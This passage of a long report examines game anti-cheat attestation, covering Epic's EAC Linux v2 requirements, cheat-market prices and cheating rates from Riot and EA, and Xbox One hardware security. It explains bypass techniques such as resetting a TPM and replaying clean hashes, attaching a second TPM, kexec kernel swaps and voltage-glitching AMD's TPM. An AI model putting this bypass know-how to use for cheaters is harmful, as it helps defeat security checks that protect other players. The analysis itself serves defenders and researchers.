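Flaws in the layers beneath Windows are more serious. The Secure Kernel signs the report, so an attacker who took control of that kernel could sign a false report. Jagt's thesis is about security bugs in the Secure Kernel. The firmware can also supply a false measurement, which a genuine signature can't correct. The motherboards that Riot's researchers examined in 2025 reported to Windows that they were protecting memory during startup when they weren't.

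Cheating devices outside the computer may not appear in the report. A DMA card needs no driver of its own, so the server has to rely on the IOMMU to block it. A pixelbot on a second computer can send its input through an imitation mouse, which Windows can operate with the same standard mouse driver that appears in honest players' reports.

The signature also proves only that a genuine TPM produced the report, so a cheater who can reset the TPM or substitute a second one may be able to get a valid signature on a false record.

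## October to December 2026: attestation without a kernel driver on Linux

Riot's checks for on-demand mode rely on a Windows kernel that only Microsoft can build and sign. Linux has no equivalent authority. Anyone may download, change and compile the Linux kernel's source code, then start a computer with the result. Most people install a distribution such as Ubuntu or Fedora, which is a complete operating system built around the kernel, but they can still replace its kernel.

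Suppose the defender from the earlier example plays on Linux and uses a wallhack to follow the runner behind the corner. On Windows, the cheat maker would need to get code past the driver signing rules to hide the wallhack from the list of running programs. On Linux, the cheat maker can rewrite the function that produces the list and give customers the modified kernel. An anti-cheat driver would not solve the problem, because it would run inside that kernel and depend on it for information.

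Easy Anti-Cheat, which Epic Games owns, has supported games written for Linux since 2014. In 2021 it added support for Windows games run on Linux through Wine or Proton, but this version ran only in user mode (GamingOnLinux, 2022). In 2022 Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, refused to bring Fortnite to the Steam Deck, Valve's Linux-based handheld. PC Gamer's *Highguard requires Secure Boot and Easy Anti-Cheat to run* quotes his doubt that Epic could fight cheating at scale under "a wide array of kernel configurations including custom ones".

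Other games accepted the weaker protection. In April, the official site of Rocket League, another Epic game, announced that Easy Anti-Cheat was now compulsory for online play on PC, but that the game would still run on the Steam Deck and Linux (Rocket League, 2026). Ubisoft instead withdrew For Honor from Linux because it could not protect the game meaningfully there, according to *Epic Games Wants Linux Gamers. It's Rebuilding EAC For Fortnite* (Rudra, 2026).

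### Eight requirements and the attacks behind them

On 14 October 2026, Epic announced a replacement called EAC Linux v2, which it would try first in Fortnite. Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) explains that EAC Linux v2 has no kernel driver. Instead, the computer has to prove that it started a kernel Epic recognises, and the anti-cheat then uses protections built into that kernel.

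| Requirement | Attack |
|---|---|
| Kernel and kernel modules signed with a known key | Running an altered kernel that gives the anti-cheat false information |
| TPM 2.0 | Editing the record of what the computer loaded |
| Secure Boot, with known keys only | Running a bootkit, or signing an altered kernel with the owner's own key |
| Measured boot | Starting other software without leaving a record |
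| IOMMU on, with passthrough off | Reading the game's memory with a DMA card |
| Kernel lockdown in integrity mode | Using administrator rights to change the running kernel |
| kexec off | Starting an approved kernel, then swapping it for another |
| BPF security module on | Reading or changing the game's memory from another program |

Some of these are specific to Linux. The administrator account, root, can normally change almost anything on the machine, including the running kernel. Lockdown's integrity mode protects the running kernel by stopping root from loading unsigned modules (Linux's equivalent of drivers) or writing to physical memory. According to OpenNET's *Тестирование Epic Games Launcher для Linux* (2026), lockdown also restricts several debugging tools and forbids hibernation, which saves memory to disk, where the owner could edit it before waking the computer.

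The kexec feature lets a running kernel start another one without restarting the computer. A cheater could start Ubuntu's genuine kernel, let the TPM record it, and then use kexec to switch to an altered kernel while the TPM's record still described Ubuntu's.

Passthrough is a setting that lets devices use physical addresses even when the IOMMU is on, so the cheater's card could read the runner's position as if the computer had no IOMMU. Epic exempts handheld devices from the IOMMU requirement, presumably with the Steam Deck in mind.

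### Whose keys count

Secure Boot alone would not keep out a homemade kernel, because most owners can add their own key. altwazar (2026), in *Epic Games переделывает античит и планирует обеспечить запуск Fortnite под линуксом*, describes how Linux usually starts on a PC with Secure Boot. The firmware uses Microsoft's key to verify shim, a small program that Microsoft signs for large distributions. Shim contains the distribution's key and uses it to verify the kernel. Smaller distributions reuse a larger one's shim and ask the user to register an additional key. Anyone, including a cheat maker, can create such a key.

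Epic therefore keeps a list of keys it trusts and uses measured boot to see which keys a computer used. In October it planned to include keys from Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, SUSE, Rocky Linux, AlmaLinux, Microsoft and Universal Blue, the project behind the gaming distribution Bazzite. Epic will maintain the list itself at first and hopes to make it open source later.

The list also lets Epic recognise the organisations that sign kernels instead of having to recognise every kernel. This addresses a common objection to attestation on home computers, made by a reader called Cyberax in a 2025 discussion on the Linux news site LWN, that nobody can calculate in advance what hashes an arbitrary PC should produce. But trusting a key means trusting everything its holder has signed, including old kernels with flaws discovered later. A cheater could look for one of those kernels, as others look for flawed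 drivers on Windows, and Epic would have to notice the old version in the boot log and reject it.

Some honest users will also fail the checks. Epic requires modules from outside the kernel's source code, such as NVIDIA's graphics drivers, to be signed by an organisation with a known key. Some Linux systems compile these drivers on the owner's computer and sign them with a key created there, which would not qualify. Rudra reports that a failed check produces an error message, not a ban. The checks run only when a protected game starts, and Linuxiac's *Epic Games Confirms Fortnite Is Coming to Linux with New Easy Anti-Cheat* (2026) notes that players can keep a separate startup menu entry with the strict settings and leave their normal system unchanged.

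That arrangement partly answers an objection common among Linux users. A commenter on GamingOnLinux (2026), who wanted companies to rely on their servers instead, wrote, "My system is no gaming console, it is also a productive machine." Members of the Ubuntu community began discussing Epic's requirements immediately. According to OpenNET, they worried about privacy, about giving malware more to attack, and about the Chinese company Tencent, which owns a large stake in Epic. They suggested keeping Easy Anti-Cheat out of Ubuntu's main software collection, warning users of the risks, and offering a separate startup configuration for those who want it.

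### Small programs in place of a driver

Epic's replacement for the driver uses eBPF, a Linux feature for adding small programs to a running kernel. Before accepting a program, the kernel checks that it can't run forever or use memory in forbidden ways, a check it doesn't apply to ordinary drivers.

Linux also checks at fixed points whether to allow an operation, such as one program opening another's memory. The BPF security module lets an eBPF program take part in those decisions. When the defender's wallhack tries to read Fortnite's memory, the kernel runs Epic's program, which can identify the requesting process and its target. Epic's program returns a refusal, and the kernel denies the request. BattlEye's driver does much the same on Windows by removing the read permission from a handle.

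A cheater with root access might try to shut down the anti-cheat first. *OdinSight*, a project at Aalborg University in Denmark, shows how an anti-cheat of this kind can resist this. A background service checks the kernel, loads the eBPF programs and only then starts the game. One of the two main programs protects the game, and the other blocks interference with the service. Several Linux games ran under this protection in the project's tests.

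Epic also uses a background service, which players install the first time they start a protected game and which runs only while the game is open. EAC Linux v2 adds no driver, as Epic says, but its eBPF programs still run in the kernel. Omitting the driver removes one danger, because criminals cannot install it on computers that have never had the game, as they did with Genshin Impact's signed driver.

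The accuracy of the eBPF programs' reports depends on the kernel that runs them. A modified kernel could skip Epic's program whenever the wallhack tries to access memory, or falsely report to the service that the program had run. The protection is therefore only as reliable as the proof that the computer started an approved kernel.

### A genuine signature on a false record

Matthew Garrett, a developer who works on Linux, firmware and security, challenged that proof the next day. In *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable*, Garrett (2026) acknowledges that a cheater cannot just invent a report and sign it, because the server checks the TPM manufacturer's certificate. *Yes for DRM* (excors, 2025), another comment in the LWN discussion, describes how this check already helps. Some cheats run a hypervisor that imitates a TPM in software, and attestation lets an anti-cheat expose the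 imitation.

However, a real TPM only records the hashes that software sends it and does not measure the computer itself. Measured boot works only if those hashes stay in the TPM's registers until the whole computer restarts.

Many desktop motherboards have the TPM on a small plug-in module. Garrett points out that someone with access to the board can reset this module while the computer keeps running, which returns its registers to their starting values. An ordinary program can then fill them with the hashes from an untampered startup.

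Suppose startup adds two entries to a register using the toy hash from the previous section, which keeps the remainder after division by 97. The entry for "Secure Boot is on" hashes to 20. The entry for the key that signed the kernel hashes to 47 if the key is Ubuntu's and 52 if it is the cheater's own.

| Startup | After the Secure Boot entry | After the key entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu's kernel | 0020 → 20 | 2047 → 10 |
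| Altered kernel | 0020 → 20 | 2052 → 15 |
| Altered kernel, after a reset and replay | 0020 → 20 | 2047 → 10 |

Without the reset, the server would receive 15 and refuse to let the player in, but after the reset it receives 10. The server's nonce doesn't prevent this, because the TPM signs the report after the replay and includes the current nonce. The log matches the register, and the manufacturer's certificate is genuine. Epic's eBPF programs could look for signs of the reset, but they run in the altered kernel, which can hide those signs.

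Resetting the TPM is harder if it is soldered to the motherboard or built into the processor. Garrett's alternative is to attach a second TPM through a USB adapter. The cheater fills the second chip with the hashes of a clean startup, and the altered kernel directs the anti-cheat's requests to that chip instead of the computer's own. Garrett estimates that the hardware costs about $20.

Both tricks work because the server cannot confirm that the TPM that signed the report also recorded the startup of the machine running Fortnite. It can confirm that the TPM is genuine and that its registers hold acceptable values. Computer scientists have known about this problem since at least 2008, when Bryan Parno described a version of it and named it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

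An employer can supply the link by recording each laptop's TPM key before giving the laptop to an employee. A game company can't do this, because it first encounters a computer when the owner connects it, with whatever chip the owner has chosen. Garrett concludes that remote attestation on PCs works well almost nowhere outside organisations that can record keys in advance.

His argument applies to Windows as well, since the report Riot uses also depends on a TPM. Linux is more exposed for two reasons. Its users can build an altered kernel from the published source code, whereas a Windows cheat has to modify a kernel that Microsoft designed to resist modification. On Windows, Vanguard's driver also uses full kernel privileges to search the running system for signs of a cheat, so it may still detect a cheat that falsifies the report.

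### Making the second chip expensive

Garrett himself gives the main reply, which is that a company can ban the TPM. If Epic catches a player by other means, such as detecting suspicious aim on its servers, it can block the key of the TPM that signed the player's reports, so the cheater has to buy another. Garrett thinks this may be enough to discourage people in practice, though he is unimpressed with it technically.

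An extra $20 after each ban seems too little to deter many cheaters by itself, since buyers of Windows bootkits already pay about $300. The effort may matter more than the money. Few customers will want to build such a device themselves, but cheat sellers already ship DMA cards with firmware installed and could presumably do the same with a TPM. excors is more favourable, arguing that attestation is one of several layers and only needs to make cheating awkward enough to keep the number of cheaters down.

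A stricter response is to reject separate TPM chips, as Riot does for restricted accounts. The certificate identifies the TPM's manufacturer, so a server can distinguish a chip sold as a module from one inside an Intel or AMD processor and reject the cheater's $20 module. This rule would also exclude honest players whose computers have only a separate chip, which is probably why Riot limits it to suspicious accounts. In its published requirements, Epic asks for a TPM 2.0 without specifying where it should be.

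Even this rule does not prove that the TPM is in the computer running the game. In principle, the altered kernel could forward the server's request to a second computer with a clean system and a built-in TPM, which would return a truthful report about itself. The cheater would need two computers, but many users of DMA cards already have them. When the server bans the TPM, only the second computer becomes useless for cheating, and it can be an old one.

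### Attacks on TPMs inside processors

A TPM built into a processor is usually a program rather than a separate piece of hardware. It runs in a protected part of the processor, and an attacker who gets into that part can reach the TPM's keys.

Jacob, Werling and colleagues demonstrated this on AMD processors in *faulTPM* (2023). They briefly disturbed the supply voltage of the small security processor that runs AMD's TPM, which made it accept code that AMD had not signed. They then obtained the secret that protects the TPM's stored data and recovered its full internal state. The attack worked on two generations of processors, Zen 2 and Zen 3, and took two to three hours of physical access and about $200 of ordinary equipment. They used it to defeat disk encryption, not anti-cheat. But anyone who has a TPM's keys can sign any record with them in software, so an attacker would no longer need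 to reset the chip.

AMD responded that its processors' security is not typically designed to prevent physical attacks. Gigabyte's medium rating for the motherboard flaw reflected the same assumption that security is meant to protect the machine's owner.

Intel's built-in TPM has also had a flaw. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues found in *TPM-FAIL* (2020) that the time it took to produce a signature varied slightly with the secret key. By timing many signatures, they recovered a signing key in 4 to 20 minutes without touching the hardware. Intel had released a firmware update by the time they published.

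More flaws have appeared since *faulTPM*. In 2025, the Trusted Computing Group disclosed an error in the sample code that manufacturers use to build TPMs. The error let a program on the computer read data outside its permitted area or crash the TPM. AMD's built-in TPMs were among those affected, and motherboard makers distributed corrected firmware. As with the IOMMU flaw, a cheater may prefer not to install the corrected firmware.

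None of these researchers reported a cheat that used their method, and a key stolen from one processor would be hard to sell. If a hundred customers signed their reports with the same key, the server would detect the same TPM in a hundred computers and could ban them all together, as companies do with everyone who uses a cheat signed with the same stolen certificate. A careful seller would have to attack a new processor for every few customers. This makes a built-in TPM much better protection than a $20 module, though researchers have since forged attestation even from servers built for AI.

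### Fortnite on Linux, without tournaments or Steam's devices

Epic released Fortnite for Linux as a beta on 2 December 2026, seven weeks after the announcement. It is the Windows version, running through Proton. Epic Games' *EAC Linux v2 Brings Fortnite to Linux in Beta* (2026) lists successful tests on Bazzite, CachyOS, Fedora, Omarchy and Ubuntu, and Epic expects the game to run on any distribution that meets the requirements. CachyOS and Omarchy were not among the projects whose keys Epic planned to accept in October. Both derive from Arch Linux. At the time, altwazar said that Arch left signing to users who wanted it, but that this could change as soon as a recognised key became useful.

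Linux players cannot enter tournaments, which have "special integrity requirements that are not yet supported". EAC Linux v2 already requires, on desktop computers, the three features that Epic requires for Windows tournaments, and Epic has not explained what is missing. One possible reason is the lack of a kernel driver. Another is Garrett's objection, because a player competing for prize money has more reason than most to spend $20 on a second chip.

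The beta also excludes the Steam Deck and the Steam Machine, Valve's compact gaming PC. Valve began selling the Steam Machine in late June 2026 from $1,049, according to Homola's *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil* (2026). Battlefield, Valorant and Call of Duty do not run on the Steam Machine. Both devices use SteamOS, Valve's own Linux distribution. 2game.info's *FortniteがLinuxでベータ開始 Steam DeckはSecure Bootの壁で対象外* (2026) reports that SteamOS was the most common distribution among Linux users in Steam's November survey, at 21.66%.

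In October, Epic wrote of an open line of communication with Valve and of supporting Valve's devices as far as technically possible. By December its tone was sharper, and it said Fortnite will come to the devices if Valve either adds Secure Boot to their firmware settings and signs SteamOS, or helps to develop a different kind of anti-cheat for Linux. "The ball is in Valve's court," it wrote. In October, Epic had said it would prefer an alternative in which the operating system keeps the player's data out of the anti-cheat's reach and guarantees that nobody can tamper with the game. Companies have tried to build this with virtual machines, but Epic concedes that no such system has been widely adopted.

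Valve could sign SteamOS without stopping owners from running their own kernels. They could leave Secure Boot off, as PC owners can, and give up only the games that require it. Because Valve makes the devices as well as the operating system, it could also record each device's TPM key at the factory, much as an employer records the keys of its laptops. No distribution for ordinary PCs can do this. If Valve shared the keys with Epic, Epic's server could reject a report that was labeled as coming from a Steam Deck but came from a $20 module.

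## How much cheating is left, and what it costs: figures from 2024 to 2026

A $20 chip may get a cheater past Epic's checks on Linux, and there are ways around each of the Windows defences too. Whether the defences are worth the burden they place on honest players depends on how many people still cheat and how much they have to pay to do so. Researchers can study prices from outside because cheat sellers advertise them openly. The number of cheaters is much harder to establish, because most of the figures come from the companies trying to catch them.

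### Eighty cheat shops

The most detailed public study of the cheat market is a 2024 paper by Collins and colleagues, led from the University of Birmingham. They found about 20 cheat shops through web searches, then used a traffic-tracking service to look for similar sites until no new ones turned up. This gave them 80 shops, mostly in Europe and North America. The shops resembled ordinary online stores, with card payments, customer reviews and often a page showing which cheats currently worked. A month's subscription cost between $10 and $240.

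The shops can trade openly because selling cheats is not a crime in most countries, although South Korea and China are exceptions. Game companies have sued sellers for copyright infringement instead, with mixed results. Bungie won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats over its game Destiny 2, but lost the copyright argument against another shop. All the shops Bungie had sued were still in business when the paper came out, but only one still sold a cheat for Destiny 2.

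No shop publishes its sales, so the researchers estimated them from web traffic. They assumed that between 0.7% and 4% of visits end in a purchase, a standard range for online shops. Sky Cheats, for example, had 197,463 visits a month and an average monthly price of $92.43, which gives about 1,380 buyers and $128,000 in revenue a month at 0.7%, or about 7,900 buyers and $730,000 at 4%. For all 80 shops, the method gives 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month and $12.8 million to $73.2 million in revenue a year.

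The few available checks suggest the true figure is in the upper part of this range or above it. Records from a payment company showed that one shop, Veteran Cheats, sold 5,848 Destiny 2 cheats in 19 months, while the researchers' method gave at most 3,699. The estimate also leaves out Asian shops, sales through forums and cheats that need special hardware.

There is little newer price data. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025), a conference talk, gives a range of $12 to $220 a month, but its price table repeats the figures from 2023. SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026) reports a much larger estimate of the market from Intorqa, a game security company. Intorqa puts cheat subscriptions at $3.5 billion worldwide and related services, such as tools that fake hardware identifiers, at another $5 billion.

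Intorqa's worldwide estimate of $3.5 billion a year is hard to believe, even though it should be higher than an estimate for 80 shops. The Birmingham estimate works out at about $35 per buyer per month. At that price, $3.5 billion a year would require more than 8 million year-round subscribers, 48 times the highest estimate of buyers at the 80 shops. Intorqa also has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

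### Do stronger defences make cheats more expensive?

To compare prices with defences, the Birmingham researchers ran 14 tests on 11 shooters in late 2023. They wrote small programs that imitated parts of a cheat, such as changing the game's files or putting code into the kernel, and recorded whether the anti-cheat blocked the attempt, crashed the game or banned the account. They did not buy real cheats, for ethical reasons, so an anti-cheat that mainly detects known cheats may have scored lower than it deserved. They also did not test detection on the server.

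The table lists the games from strongest to weakest anti-cheat. The last column shows how much of the time the average cheat was working over 37 days, according to the status pages of nine shops.

| Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Average time cheats worked |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from startup | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 69.8% |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 87.7% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 83.3% |
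| The Finals | Kernel | 83.4% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 73.8% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 77.2% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 86.2% |
| Team Fortress 2 (tied with Counter-Strike 2) | User mode | 100% (one cheat) |
| Battlefield 1 | Mostly on the server | 98% |

A kernel driver helped but did not guarantee a good score. Warzone's driver detected none of the tests that involved the kernel. Overwatch 2, which had no driver, scored better, partly because it banned accounts for minor offences and required a new phone number for each replacement account.

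Cheats tended to have a higher average price in games with stronger anti-cheat. The correlation was 0.948, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A game's popularity had almost no relationship with price. Cheats for games with stronger anti-cheat also tended to have more downtime, which raises their real price further. If a cheat costs $100 a month but works only half the time, a full month of cheating costs $200.

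This is good evidence that strong defences make cheats more expensive, though 0.948 looks more precise than it is, because there were only 11 games, several shared an anti-cheat, and the researchers had to turn their own ranking into a numerical scale. The downtime figures also have exceptions. Battlefield 2042 had the third-strongest anti-cheat, but its cheats worked slightly more of the time than those for Counter-Strike 2. In every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat stayed up for the whole period. If the seller's status page was accurate, someone who chose the right shop could have cheated in Valorant every day.

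The study did not measure how many people cheated in each game, so it can't show how many potential cheaters the higher prices put off.

### Riot's 0.7%

In June 2026, Koskinas reported that cheaters appear in about 0.7% of ranked PC matches in League of Legends and Valorant. At that rate, someone who plays 100 matches has about a 50% chance of meeting at least one cheater (1 − 0.993^100). Some of those cheaters would be on the player's own team, so the chance of facing one as an opponent is closer to 30%.

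Both calculations assume that matches are independent. But the game groups players by skill and region, so people in some groups probably meet far more cheaters than people in others.

Koskinas divides the affected matches by the method the cheater used, with bootkits as a separate category. Almost two decades ago, cheaters could simply change the memory of the running game, but such cheats are now a small minority. For the last five years, the most popular methods have been kernel cheats, DMA cards and pixelbots, and kernel cheats are still the most common.

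Two other categories cover cheaters whose method Riot often can't identify. One is for players whose anti-cheat session shows signs of tampering, usually because they tried to evade a hardware ban or a security requirement. The other is for players Riot's server caught through their behaviour in Valorant. Some of these players presumably used kernel cheats or pixelbots, so the split is approximate.

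Riot's breakdown also covers only cheaters it eventually banned. Vanguard can monitor less on Windows 10, so it probably misses more cheaters there, and cheaters' preference for old versions of Windows may be stronger than the breakdown shows.

### EA's figures for Battlefield 6

EA publishes a different measure for Battlefield 6, which it calls the match infection rate. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), a post on the January figures, defines it as the percentage of matches with at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. Suspicion can come from player reports or social media videos, which EA does not accept as proof for a ban. The rate was about 2% in the game's first week in October 2025, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Only 2% of Battlefield 6 matches during launch week*.

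EA also counts the cheating and tampering attempts that Javelin, its anti-cheat, blocks before they can affect a match. The September figures in the table come from *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Infection rate at the start | Infection rate at the end | Blocked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.38% | 3.60% | 384,918 |
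| April | 2.39% | 4.68% | 168,568 |
| May | 4.81% | 5.09% | 218,695 |
| June | 5.52% | 6.59% | 226,592 |
| July (new definition) | 4.62% | 4.76% | 277,649 |
| September (new definition) | 3.51% | 3.41% | 439,945 |

The count of blocked attempts shows that Javelin regularly stops something, but not how much gets through. If Javelin blocks 90 of 100 attempts one month and 180 of 200 the next, the count doubles, but so does the number of successful attempts, from 10 to 20. The count can also rise because detection has improved or because one person tries ten times. In April the count was the lowest in the table, while the infection rate almost doubled.

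EA's count of struggling cheat sellers has a similar problem. In September, 107 of the 111 cheat products, sellers and communities it was tracking had had trouble, such as downtime or a warning that their cheat was detectable. But in June the share was almost as high, at 107 of 112, and the infection rate was the highest of the year.

The daily infection rates are more informative because they show cheat makers responding to a particular defence. EA saved up several new detections and switched them on when ranked play began on 12 May. The rate fell from 5.61% on 11 May to 3.14% on 19 May. EA says most cheat developers were by then switching to ways of faking a TPM. It had known about these tricks but tolerated them because the TPM did not work properly on some honest players' motherboards. The rate climbed back to 5.09% by the end of the month.

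EA ended this exception in late August, after motherboard makers had fixed the known faults. About 1.24% of active players did not comply with the requirement, and EA says most of them were faking their hardware or were linked to bots or cheating. According to *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026), the infection rate had already fallen before the change, from 4.64% at the start of August to 2.89% on the 25th. In September it ranged from 3.27% to 3.64%. The stricter rule may have prevented another rise like the one in May, but it did not produce a visible drop.

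### Counting the cheaters nobody caught

PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* reports that players have questioned these figures, asking how a company can know what share of cheaters it stops if the best ones are never found.

A company's count of cheaters depends on how many there are and what share it detects, so better detection can make cheating appear to increase. EA gives this as one reason for the rise in January, when it learned to detect six more cheats designed to avoid attention. Ban counts also depend on both. *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that Javelin is banning 51% more cheaters in Apex Legends than the system it replaced. That probably reflects better detection, but more cheating would have the same effect.

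Counting suspects captures some of the cheaters a company can't prove guilty, but it also includes honest players. During the summer, EA noticed that its infection rate was rising with no matching change among known cheat makers. Players were reporting skilled opponents, especially helicopter pilots and other vehicle users. One account had reported almost everyone in every match it played. EA now excludes people who attract reports for a long time but trigger no other alarm and repeatedly pass a manual review. Kicevski notes that this change of definition lowered the closing rate for June from 6.59% to 4.62%, a drop of nearly a third.

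EA also revises its rates as evidence comes in. The figure for 31 December 2025 fell from 3.09% to 2.28% within about a month. Small changes from month to month are therefore unreliable until the revisions are complete.

Riot's figure of 0.7% and Battlefield's 3.41% are roughly alike given the difference in match size, so they don't show that Battlefield has five times as many cheaters. A Riot match has ten players, while a Battlefield match can have 64. If 7 in every 10,000 players cheated in both, a cheater would appear in 0.7% of the ten-player matches and 4.4% of the 64-player ones. The comparison is inexact because EA counts suspected cheaters and Riot does not.

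The best outside check is a hand review of Counter-Strike 2 matches by Loo and colleagues, who found that Valve had banned only about a quarter of the cheaters they could identify. If Riot also missed three out of four cheaters, and each cheater played in a different match, its 0.7% would become 2.8%. Riot probably misses a smaller share, because Vanguard is much stronger than Valve's anti-cheat, but nobody outside the company has done a similar review of its games.

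Surveys that ask players whether they have ever come across cheating are a limited guide to how often it happens. The Finnish bachelor's thesis *Miten ydintason huijauksenestojärjestelmät tasapainottuvat tehokkuuden ja pelaajien yksityisyyden välillä online-videopeleissä?* (Karjalainen, 2025) cites a survey of about 2,000 players in which 80% had come across cheating in online games. That result is compatible with Riot's figure, because even at 0.7% per match, a player's chance of having met a cheater passes 80% after 230 matches, which many people play in a year.

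Other attempts rely on even weaker evidence. A Battlefield player called Cru3lr4Ge argued on EA's forum that the 2% rate failed a basic statistical test when compared with what players observe, but players often mistake skill for cheating, as they did with the helicopter pilots. Surfshark (2026) compared games by how often people searched the web for cheats. These searches indicate interest in cheating, but someone who searches for a cheat may never buy one.

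### What a cheater has to pay

No anti-cheat has eliminated cheating, so defenders of anti-cheat usually argue that it works by making cheating more expensive. Koskinas compares it to door locks, which burglars can pick but which still make burglary harder. Each defence removes a relatively cheap method, and the cheater has to switch to a more expensive one or stop.

| Method | Price | Main defence against it |
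|---|---|---|
| Software cheat | $10 to $240 a month | Kernel anti-cheat, driver blocklists and memory integrity |
| Bootkit | About $300 | Secure Boot |
| DMA card | About $6,000 | IOMMU |

The first price comes from the Birmingham survey and the other two from Riot, which has some reason to make cheating sound expensive. The prices are also closer together than they seem, because a $6,000 device that lasts two years costs $250 a month, only slightly more than the most expensive software subscriptions. But the buyer has to pay the full $6,000 upfront, and may lose it if the game company starts requiring the IOMMU a month later.

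Defences can also make cheats harder to build. The 2025 talk by Collins and colleagues describes a system that gives each player a slightly different copy of the game and replaces it from time to time. A cheat usually finds an opponent's position by looking a fixed distance from a known point in memory. Under this system that distance differs between copies, so the cheat maker has to either prepare a separate cheat for every copy or write one that locates the data by recognising the code around it, which takes more skill and time.

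Alangari and Alharbi's review accepts the cost argument, based on the Birmingham evidence about prices and downtime. But high prices also reward sellers who get past a strong anti-cheat. The shops whose status pages the Birmingham researchers monitored offered 29 cheats for Fortnite and 17 for Valorant, compared with 11 for the much less protected Counter-Strike 2. The overall relationship between anti-cheat strength and the number of cheats on sale was weak, but it does not suggest that strong defences drive sellers away.

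### Cheats written by AI

AI coding agents reduce the labour of writing a cheat, which is one of the things anti-cheat companies have been trying to increase. Many of the cheats Riot now finds each belong to a single user.

This threatens the advantage that anti-cheat companies have over cheat shops. Suppose it takes $20,000 of a developer's time each month to keep a cheat working. Shared among 500 subscribers, that is $40 each. The anti-cheat company has to buy only one copy to learn how to recognise the cheat, and can then ban all 500 customers. A private cheat would avoid this risk, but its one user would have to pay the full $20,000. If AI did the same work for a hundredth of the cost, the private cheat would cost $200 a month, which is within the range that shops already charge, and the company would catch only one person when it detected the cheat.

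Koskinas says guarding the ways into the kernel has let Vanguard keep pace, and the available figures are consistent with that. In mid-2024, about 1 in 200 ranked League matches had a cheater using a script. The 0.7% figure from June 2026 also covers Valorant and includes every kind of cheat, so the cheating Riot detects has not risen sharply. However, Riot is most likely to miss cheats that have only one user. AI tools can presumably also search old signed drivers for flaws, which would make it easier to get into the kernel.

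Pixelbots are a harder test of the cost argument because they don't need the kernel. A simple colorbot for Valorant costs little more than the AI subscription, far less than anything in the price table. Koskinas jokes that the makers of such cheats spend more on AI than Riot spends on banning them, but that applies to crude ones that run on the gaming computer. Better ones run on separate hardware, which costs more to set up but makes them much harder to catch.

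AI does not reduce what a cheater loses when caught. Someone banned through the TPM in their processor has to replace the processor or wait for the ban to expire, whether they bought the cheat or had an AI write it.

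## 2013 to 2026: hardware built to resist its holder, from consoles to AI servers

A gaming PC contains parts from many manufacturers, and an anti-cheat company has to work with whatever the owner has installed. But a console maker chooses every chip, so it can design the whole machine to resist tampering by its owner. AI companies that want to run a model on a customer's computer need similar hardware to keep its weights secret.

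### The Xbox One trusts only its processor

Console makers often sell their machines at a loss and earn the money back from games. Piracy can therefore threaten a console maker's survival, according to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a conference report by the firmware company 3mdeb. The console has to withstand an owner who can open the case and attach equipment to any wire.

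Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, was poorly protected against its owner. It kept a secret block of startup code in one chip and sent it unencrypted to the processor. The connection was very fast, which made the code hard to intercept, but simple custom hardware could capture it. Microsoft later became more ambitious. The slides for *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) quote an old security rule that if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to your computer, "it's not your computer anymore", and the next line is "We aspire to do more".

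In the 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained how the company had designed the Xbox One, released in 2013. Chen's team worked with the chip maker AMD on a custom processor and trusted nothing outside it, because an owner could replace the hard drive, disc drive or memory with a device that imitates it. Altering the processor itself would mean working on structures 28 nanometres across, which would cost far more than a pirate could save.

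This rule determined how the console handles a game. The game arrives encrypted, and the processor decrypts it, then encrypts it again with a different key before storing it in memory. A device wired to the memory chips therefore records only scrambled data.

The keys stay inside the processor chip, where a small security processor controls startup. 3mdeb reports that each key is available only during the startup stage that needs it. The boot ROM is the first code that runs, and the manufacturer builds it permanently into the silicon. Only the boot ROM can access the most important key, so later software can't reveal it. The security processor also records a hash of each stage, much as a TPM does, and uses tiny fuses to stop the owner from going back to an older, flawed version of the system.

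Chen's team at Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to stop every attack. Someone who expected to pirate fewer than ten games would then save money by buying them. A semiconductor laboratory could probably defeat the design, but the team assumed that a pirate would not spend thousands of dollars on laboratory equipment.

### How long the design lasted

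When Chen gave the talk, the Xbox One had been on sale for almost six years, and nobody had cracked it for piracy or cheating. The first significant public exploits came in 2024 and attacked the software.

One of them, Collateral Damage, gave users control of the virtual machine that runs the console's apps. Games run in a separate virtual machine, so the exploit did not allow piracy, as De Meo explains in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew the app the exploit had used.

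A second method did expose games. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) describes how a group of enthusiasts used a flaw in one game, Warhammer: Vermintide 2, to run their own code in the virtual machine reserved for games. They then got the console to open another game they had a licence for and copied its decrypted files to a PC. A system update blocked the first version of the method, but the group found another that worked on three system versions.

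Lander Brandt, who helped write Collateral Damage, commented in crtasm's discussion thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* that its developers had not expected the contents of games to be accessible in this way. A console has to decrypt a game to run it, and the group had found a place where their code could read the decrypted contents without breaking the encryption. This exposed the contents of some games, but Microsoft kept control of what its consoles would play, and the group still couldn't make an ordinary one run a pirated copy.

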